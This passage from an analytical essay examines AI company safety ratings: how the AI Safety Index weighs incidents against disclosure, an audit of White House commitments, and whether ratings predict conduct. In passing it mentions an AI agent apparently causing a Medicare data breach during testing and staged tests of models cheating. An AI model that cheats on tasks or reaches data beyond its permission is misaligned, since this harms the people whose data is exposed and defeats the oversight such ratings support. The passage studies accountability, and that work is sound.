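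The AI Safety Index pulls in both directions on disclosure. An incident can lower a company's grade in the current harms domain, where one of nine indicators covers serious incidents and the company's response. Openness about the same incident can raise its grade for information sharing, where one of ten indicators covers reporting to governments and other companies. Each domain is a sixth of the overall score. If a reviewer weighted all the indicators within a domain equally, a full grade point lost for the incident and a full point gained for reporting it would nearly cancel out:

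−1/(9 × 6) + 1/(10 × 6) = −0.019 + 0.017 = −0.002

A company that discloses everything would then gain no advantage over one that never looks for incidents. Reviewers could even lower OpenAI's reporting score because it took 84 days to tell Australia. Or they could leave the breach out of the current harms indicator, because that indicator covers incidents involving a company's "AI products" and the agent seems to have been in training or under test at the time.

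### Checks on the White House commitments

Research on whether companies keep their promises has the same problem. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies that signed the 2023 commitments. They divided the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company, agreed on 76% of the marks, and settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues.

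OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Amazon and Meta each got 67%. Apple, which signed a year later than most, came last with 13%. The average was 53%. Companies did worst on securing model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero.

Wang and colleagues used only what companies had published about themselves and ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis. Some companies may therefore have kept promises without getting credit, especially on security, where secrecy can be sensible. Others got credit too easily. Four of the 30 indicators covered labelling AI-generated media, and companies that made no audio or image models could pass these without doing anything. The researchers also gave credit for a helpful step even when a company's other conduct worked against it. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children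 because it worked with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse material.

The paper's scores measure how well companies document their promises, which isn't quite what its title asks. Google ranked third on evidence up to December 2024, and about three months later it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without the report it had promised the White House. This one lapse doesn't make the score worthless, but it shows that Google's earlier reports didn't guarantee it would publish the next one.

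In a comparison of safety claims in 2025, Stein-Perlman found that Anthropic had changed the security standard for its stronger models just before the company had to meet it. The change excluded some insiders with access to the systems that handle model weights. Stein-Perlman presumes that Anthropic couldn't have met the old version. A grader who checked only whether the company complied with its current standard would have missed the change.

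### Testing whether ratings predict conduct

None of this work tests whether a company with a better rating later behaves better. A proper test would need incidents that outsiders find, because a company controls how hard it looks for its own. Relying on victims to report incidents isn't enough, since Australian officials learned of the Medicare breach from OpenAI. Ideally, an independent group would run the same tasks on every company's models and search the logs in the same way.

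The results should also be reported as rates. Nineteen incidents in ten million runs is 1.9 per million, while four incidents in one million runs is about twice that rate. Even rates can mislead when there are few incidents. If two companies with the same true rate and the same amount of use had 29 incidents between them, chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 19 to 10 about 14% of the time.

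Finally, to test whether ratings predict incidents, the ratings must be set before the incidents become known. If reviewers lower OpenAI's grade because of the Medicare breach, the lower grade isn't evidence that ratings predict breaches.

The July 2026 ratings and Gray Swan's cheating tests from December 2026 happen to meet these conditions roughly. Gray Swan is independent of the index, it reports cheating per run, and the ratings came five months earlier. For the four companies in both, taking each one's best-behaved model, the order on safety was Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. On cheating, from least to most, it was OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Only the first two change places, so the rank correlation is:

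1 − (6 × 2) / (4 × 15) = 0.8

This result is promising but weak. Four companies can be ranked in only 24 orders, and 4 of those would match at least this well, so a random order would do so 17% of the time. Using Google's worst model instead of its best puts Google behind xAI and lowers the correlation to 0.6. The tests also cover only one kind of misbehaviour, in staged scenarios.

Capability rank would have predicted the result just as well, because OpenAI and Anthropic were tied for first, with Google third and xAI behind. A better test would include companies whose safety ratings don't match their capabilities, such as G42, which has a well-rated framework but no frontier model, and Alibaba, which has a strong model but no framework.
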